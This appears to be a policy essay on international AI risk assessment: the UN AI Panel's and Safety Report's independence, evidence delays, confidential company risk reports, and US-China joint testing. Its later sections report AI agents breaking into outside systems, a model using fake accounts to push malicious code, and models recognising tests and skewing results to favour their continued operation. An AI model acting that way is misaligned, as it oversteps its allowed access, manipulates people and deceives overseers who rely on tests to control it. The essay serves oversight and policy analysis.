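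The most obvious gain is that the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can publish quickly and bluntly. In September 2026 it issued a brief on how OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face's systems that summer. The announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), warned that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling". American delegates would probably have fought that sentence for days. But the brief came out as an unedited advance version, and Oweke notes that such briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports.

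Without government approval of its text, the Panel's credibility depends heavily on its own procedures, which are its weak point. At the IPCC and IPBES, an assembly of governments writes the rules and elected officers apply them. The UN Panel's co-chairs and up to three vice-chairs must both write and apply the rules. Oweke also points out that four of the 40 members have their main jobs at large American technology companies.

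Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, object that the Panel presented a broad consensus when its mandate was to show where scientists disagree, and that it criticised developers for testing their own models while relying on developers' evidence for its claims about what AI can do. They found no evidence that anyone had captured the Panel, but they want it to publish how it reaches conclusions, how it treats minority views and what interests each member has. They also want a committee that can keep members out of discussions where they have a conflict of interest. Dignum served on the UN advisory body that proposed the Panel, so this criticism does not come from an opponent of having one.

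Most of these remedies would cost little and need no government's permission. The delay in adopting them has already left the Panel open to criticism. Ahmed (2026) alleged in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the Panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Such ties would not prove that donors influenced its findings, but the Panel could answer the charge more easily if it had published its members' interests from the start.

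### One scientist at the head of both assessments

Because Bengio chairs the Safety Report and co-chairs the UN Panel, the two teams can coordinate without a formal agreement. They are also less likely to use the same term in different senses, an inconsistency that a government could exploit. Pouget and colleagues had suggested that the two bodies share advisers, experts or staff.

But they also warned that if the bodies became too entangled, trouble in one would spread to the other. Shared leadership makes this more likely. A government that distrusts Bengio has a reason to dismiss both reports, and a conflict-of-interest scandal at the UN Panel would also damage the Safety Report. Bengio's institute, Mila, helps run the Safety Report and says that several members of its community also contributed to the UN report.

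Critics also think that Bengio's concerns have shaped what the UN Panel emphasises. Tucker and colleagues observe that the Panel gave more attention to frontier AI and catastrophe than to the harm existing systems do, and that this matches the research interests of some of its most prominent members. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that Bengio's focus on existential risk influenced the Panel's definition of AI, and that the definition draws attention to what systems do and away from the people who build them.

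These critics may overestimate Bengio's control. He has the final say over the Safety Report, but at the UN he shares the chair with Ressa, who is known for exposing disinformation on existing platforms, and works with 38 other members. The emphasis on catastrophe may also reflect the evidence available in 2026. Readers would have more reason to believe this if different scientists led the two assessments and both reached the same conclusions. It would be easier to replace Bengio at the Safety Report, whose chair is not elected, than at the UN Panel, whose members elected him.

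### Endorsing findings without editing them

Governments disagree about what would make the UN Panel legitimate. Digital Watch reported that when the General Assembly appointed the Panel's members, Britain described trust in its independence and rigour as "essential ingredients" of its legitimacy, while Iran insisted that "the voice of developing countries must be heard". Line-by-line approval would satisfy Iran better than Britain, whereas the present design suits Britain better. The present design has not satisfied the United States, which had no text to amend and instead voted against the members' appointment.

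The radiation committee's practice suggests a way to give governments a role without letting them edit the science. Experts would publish their findings first, and governments would then decide which ones to endorse. Governments could do this with a few of the Panel's findings at the next Global Dialogue, in May 2027. If a government refused to endorse a finding, the finding would stay in the published text and the refusal would be public.

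The United States and China could do the same in private. Each could mark the sentences in the 2026 Safety Report that it accepts, and their delegations could compare lists. They might both accept, for example, that models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them. They could then start work on better tests without endorsing the rest of the report or asking 193 other governments to agree.

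## Can the evidence arrive in time, and can rivals share it?

The 2026 Safety Report uses only research published before December 2025. If American and Chinese officials met in December 2026 to mark the sentences they accept in it, the evidence would be at least a year old. AI companies hold much of the newer evidence and don't want to publish anything that would help a competitor. Governments have even stronger reasons to keep their own test results secret.

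### The evidence dilemma

Both international assessments describe the evidence dilemma, the choice between acting on weak evidence and waiting until it may be too late. Bengio and colleagues say that acting early is risky too, since the measures may be ineffective or unnecessary. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI puts more weight on the danger of waiting.

Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that a danger is real and would cause $100 billion of damage, and that a $10 billion safety measure would prevent all of it if taken now. A government that waits a year will know whether the danger is real, but by then the measure will prevent only half of the damage. Waiting therefore carries a one-in-five chance of paying $10 billion and losing another $50 billion, an expected cost of $12 billion, so the government does better to act now. If it could know in three months, when the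 measure would still prevent nine-tenths of the damage, the expected cost of waiting would be only $4 billion.

The right choice therefore depends on how soon the evidence will arrive. Two governments that agree about the danger can still disagree about whether to act if one expects good evidence in three months and the other in a year.

### How old the evidence becomes

If a yearly report stops taking evidence three months before publication, its evidence is three months old when it comes out and fifteen months old just before the next edition. The average over the year is nine months. These are minimum ages, since researchers also need time to run a study and write it up.

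Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines each model's results on many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, appeared in September 2024. After that, the best score rose by about 14 points a year.

Progress has probably sped up since then. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving. The pace was about twice that of March 2024 to October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. The last column of the table shows what the delay would mean if the whole industry had doubled its pace.

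| When someone reads the report | Age of the evidence | Progress missed at 14 points a year | Progress missed at twice that pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day of publication | 3 months | 3.5 points | 7 points |
| Average over the year | 9 months | 10.5 points | 21 points |
| Day before the next edition | 15 months | 17.5 points | 35 points |

For comparison, about 16.5 points separate GPT-4 (March 2023) from OpenAI's o1 (December 2024). The shortest delay matters much less, because the index could hardly detect a change of 3.5 points when Epoch AI's margin of error for a single leading model can span six.

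The 2026 Safety Report had a shorter gap than this example, about two months, but it still aged quickly. At its evidence cutoff, the best model on the index was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 153 points. By 9 June 2026, four months after publication, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.

The delay can also exceed the American lead over China. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157 in July 2026, a level an American model had first passed in March. By this measure the American lead was about four months, although US government testers had put it at eight months for an earlier Chinese model. A report with nine-month-old evidence would describe American models that Chinese companies had already matched. Negotiators who used it to judge which abilities Chinese models still lacked would get the wrong answer.

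### An incident that both assessments missed

In January 2026, during a cybersecurity test, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to another organisation's real computer systems without permission. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but that a configuration error had connected the model to the internet.

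The incident happened after the Safety Report's evidence cutoff but before its publication in February. A later cutoff would not have helped, because Anthropic itself did not discover the incident until August. The UN Panel published on 1 July, so it missed the incident too.

Anthropic had already found three similar incidents by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did. It disclosed them on 30 July. The scan had missed one set of transcripts, which staff found while gathering material to share with METR. They then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. They found no other case as serious.

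Even an assessor who published every week could not have reported the January incident sooner, because most of the delay came from the company's failure to notice it. Outside scrutiny did help, since staff found the missing transcripts only because they were preparing data for METR.

### What companies leave out of their public reports

METR's reviews of Anthropic show how much a public report can differ from the evidence behind it. In August 2026 Anthropic published a redacted report on the risks from its own models and gave METR a fuller version.

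In METR's first review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined misalignment, where a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. They agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm had been low in July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause it. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A foreign government with only the public version would have trusted the monitoring more than METR did.

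The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the public version described the research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic also put its central estimate slightly below two, but added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk was low but thought the mid-July models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

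The difference between 1.97 and 2 is practically negligible as a measurement, but it would matter if two governments had promised to tell each other when AI doubled the speed of a company's research. An official who read the public version would conclude that the company had not reached the threshold, while one who read the private version would have to consider sending a warning.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR had seen forecasts for a future model and data on how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic's reason for secrecy is understandable, since evidence that AI is speeding up research can also show competitors how to speed up their own.

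Public data can hide a trend. Mowshowitz quotes the analyst Peter Wildeford, who argued that the recent acceleration is visible only when one includes models that companies use internally but have not released. An international panel that counted only released models could honestly report no acceleration.

### Models that recognise tests

Even full access to test results would not establish how a model behaves in ordinary use. The UN Panel warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising tests and producing misleading results that favour their continued operation. On its contents page, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models' awareness of being tested "may be more prevalent than we believe".

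Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of real tasks but behaves well whenever it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, testers will see it misbehave in 2% of them. If its successor recognises 95% of tests, they will see misbehaviour in 0.5%. The successor would look four times safer even if it misbehaved just as often in real tasks.

During one of UK AISI's tests, Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). UK AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, and both saw newer models behave better, but they disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of being tested. If a company and a friendly government's testers can't settle this, American and Chinese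 officials would find it even harder to interpret an improvement in each other's models.

### What a candid result gives away

Unlike a company, which may lose customers by revealing too much, a government may lose a weapon. Suppose a Chinese institute finds that a Chinese model can take over a controller used in many power stations. If it tells Washington, American engineers can fix the flaw, so China can no longer exploit it. If Chinese power stations use the same controller, the Americans also learn how to attack them. A poor result is sensitive too, because a government that admits its best model cannot find such flaws shows its rival that it is behind.

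A government can also reveal something by what it leaves out. If two governments both report on nine kinds of danger but only one reports on a tenth, it will suspect that the other has something to hide there. They could avoid this by agreeing, before anyone runs a test, on the subjects that neither will report on.

### Shorter and more frequent updates

Assessors can reduce the delay by publishing more often. If they issued an update every three months and stopped taking evidence one month before each, their latest evidence would be one to four months old. At 14 points of progress a year, readers would miss 1.2 to 4.7 points, compared with up to 17.5 for the yearly report.

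Both teams have started to do this. Bengio's team published two updates in the autumn of 2025, and the United Nations described its Panel, when announcing it, as "designed to move with the technology". The Panel published its September brief on the break-in at Hugging Face within months of the event.

When assessors hurry, they rely more on company data, which conflicts of interest and competition can bias, as Pouget and colleagues warned. Outside reviewers also have less time to spot the bias. Quick updates are therefore best for facts that someone can check, such as a test score or the date of an incident. They are less suitable for judgments about how likely people are to lose control of AI, because a new model seldom settles that question and a rushed panel could easily get it wrong.

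### Trusted intermediaries

Rivals can share confidential evidence through an intermediary that publishes only its conclusions. METR has shown that competing companies will accept this arrangement. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a joint assessment of the risk that AI agents inside the companies would slip out of control. METR stated that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

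The intermediary's terms matter a great deal. For the October review, Anthropic could have cut any passage or vetoed publication, but it did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues report making only minor changes in response to its comments. However, they had worked from the internal risk report alone. For the November assessment, METR had much deeper access, and Anthropic then removed most of the best evidence. Companies may be willing to show evaluators more only if they can keep more of it from being published. METR kept the right to say that Anthropic had made cuts and whether its findings depended on the removed evidence, so readers at least know that some evidence was withheld.

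Amodei, Anthropic's head, wants evaluators such as METR to work inside AI companies, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) objects that METR is too small for the job and too close socially to Anthropic, which can withdraw METR's access at any time. Gyges is right that METR lacks a bank supervisor's legal powers. But METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, which suggests that it can still reach unwelcome conclusions.

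*Evidence about risk should be transparent*, which Cotra (2026) of METR wrote in a personal capacity, raises a problem that would remain even if the intermediary were fully independent. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether an AI system might try to escape human control, so companies make few precise claims that an outsider could verify. The evaluator therefore has to use judgment, and others can't build safety standards on a judgment whose basis they can't examine.

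Sharing results between governments is also difficult because an intermediary with only two clients can hide very little. If METR reports that two of four companies have a model with some dangerous ability, a company that has one learns that one of the other three does too, but not which. If an intermediary reports that one of two countries has such a model, each government knows whether the other has it. The intermediary could instead report only whether at least one country has the ability. That would tell a government with the ability nothing about its rival, but a government without it would know that its rival had it. Including more countries would help, though few others have frontier models to test.

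Beijing is unlikely to trust an American nonprofit. A team from China, the United States and a third country, such as Singapore, might be more acceptable. Beijing and Washington would still have to let foreigners examine unreleased models, which neither has publicly offered to do.

### Confidential annexes

Assessors could also publish their main findings and put sensitive evidence in an annex for a few authorised readers. Anthropic's public and private risk reports already work roughly like this. They show that an annex is of limited use if readers can't tell from the public text that the withheld evidence supports a different conclusion. An international assessment could state, as METR does, whether each conclusion depends on evidence that readers can't see.

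Deciding who should read the annex is harder. The UN Panel includes citizens of rival countries, so no government would give it military secrets. Bengio's report has a similar problem because its reviewers include people from competing companies. If only some governments could read the annex, the others would have to accept findings they couldn't check, and the assessment would look less fair to them.

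One solution is for each government to read the full evidence only from its own companies. Mowshowitz suggests that the US Congress should ask to see METR's complete report on Anthropic. American officials could then tell their Chinese counterparts whether the public findings were accurate. The Chinese officials would have to rely on that assurance, but the two governments would at least be discussing the same published findings.

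Annexes would work best for information that is sensitive only for a short time. An unfixed software flaw is dangerous to publish, but much less so once most users have installed the fix. Assessors could therefore describe the flaw in an annex and publish the details after, say, 90 days. Training methods can stay valuable to a competitor for much longer, so a fixed publication date would not protect them well.

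### Joint testing by AI safety institutes

Joint testing can produce evidence that several governments have seen for themselves. Members of the international network of AI safety institutes, which has since changed its name, have run several exercises:

| Date | Who took part | What they tested |
|---|---|---|
| By November 2024 | Network members, led by the United States, Britain and Singapore | One model, to learn how to test across countries |
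| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and Britain as leaders, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea | Whether models follow safety rules in different languages |
| July 2025 | Network members | Safety of AI agents, including cybersecurity |
| June 2026 | Singapore and South Korea | Whether agents leak sensitive data in everyday use |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* calls the first joint testing exercise a "proof-of-concept". By the third, the institutes were testing agents, and the EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity part, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025).

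In the third exercise, the agents behaved safely in only about 40% of the English tests, UK AISI reports. The best result in any language was about 57% for one model and 35% for the other, whereas an earlier exercise with chat tasks had reached about 99%. The two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data, so the drop is not a precise measurement, but it is large enough to suggest that agents are harder to make safe than chatbots. English safeguards were slightly stronger overall, though other languages did as well or better on some risks.

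The exercises also exposed disagreement about what counts as safe. The institutes use AI models to mark many of the results, and the models' marks don't always match people's. SG AISI and KR AISI (2026), the institutes of Singapore and South Korea, attribute such mismatches to differing opinions about a task and its context. For example, an agent that copies a colleague's phone number into an email may be helping or leaking private data, depending on who will read the email. American and Chinese testers would probably disagree more often, especially about political information.

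China is not listed as a participant in any of these exercises. The United States helped to lead the first, but the Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) does not list it as a participant in the second. The countries with the most capable models have therefore had little or no part in much of this work.

### What the United States and China could test together

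The two countries could start by checking whether their testing institutes get similar results. Like the seismologists of 1984, the institutes would practise on material that holds no secrets. Each would run the same openly available model, with the same settings, on tasks drawn from a shared collection. If one institute finds that the model behaves safely in 40% of tasks and the other finds 43%, they have some reason to trust each other's results. If the other finds 70%, they need to learn why before they argue about anyone's unreleased model. With 200 randomly chosen tasks each, the results could differ by nearly 10 percentage points through chance alone, so they might agree to investigate any larger gap.

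Safety rules in English and Chinese would be a good first subject because companies in both countries serve users in both languages and the results would be of little use to a weapons designer. The two institutes could also study how often open models recognise that they are being tested.

The institutes could also compare ways of finding escaped agents by writing artificial transcripts, hiding a few break-ins among them and seeing which search methods find the most. Anthropic's experience shows that even a company with full access to its records can miss a break-in for months. Each government could keep its score private and share only the methods that worked, which would make the incident channel more useful.

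Rival governments should avoid testing each other's unreleased models for hacking or weapons-design ability, at least at first. Those tests would be the most informative, but they would also show each side what the other can do.

Relying on open models would put more of the burden on China, because Chinese companies release most of their best models openly while the strongest American ones are closed. Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 143 on Epoch AI's index in June 2026, 19 points below Claude Fable 5, which was released that month. To make the exchange fairer, the US government could ask American companies to contribute closed models they have since replaced. OpenAI's o3 led the index in April 2025 with 147 points, but by July 2026 China's Kimi K3 had scored 10 points higher, so letting Chinese scientists test o3 would give away very little.
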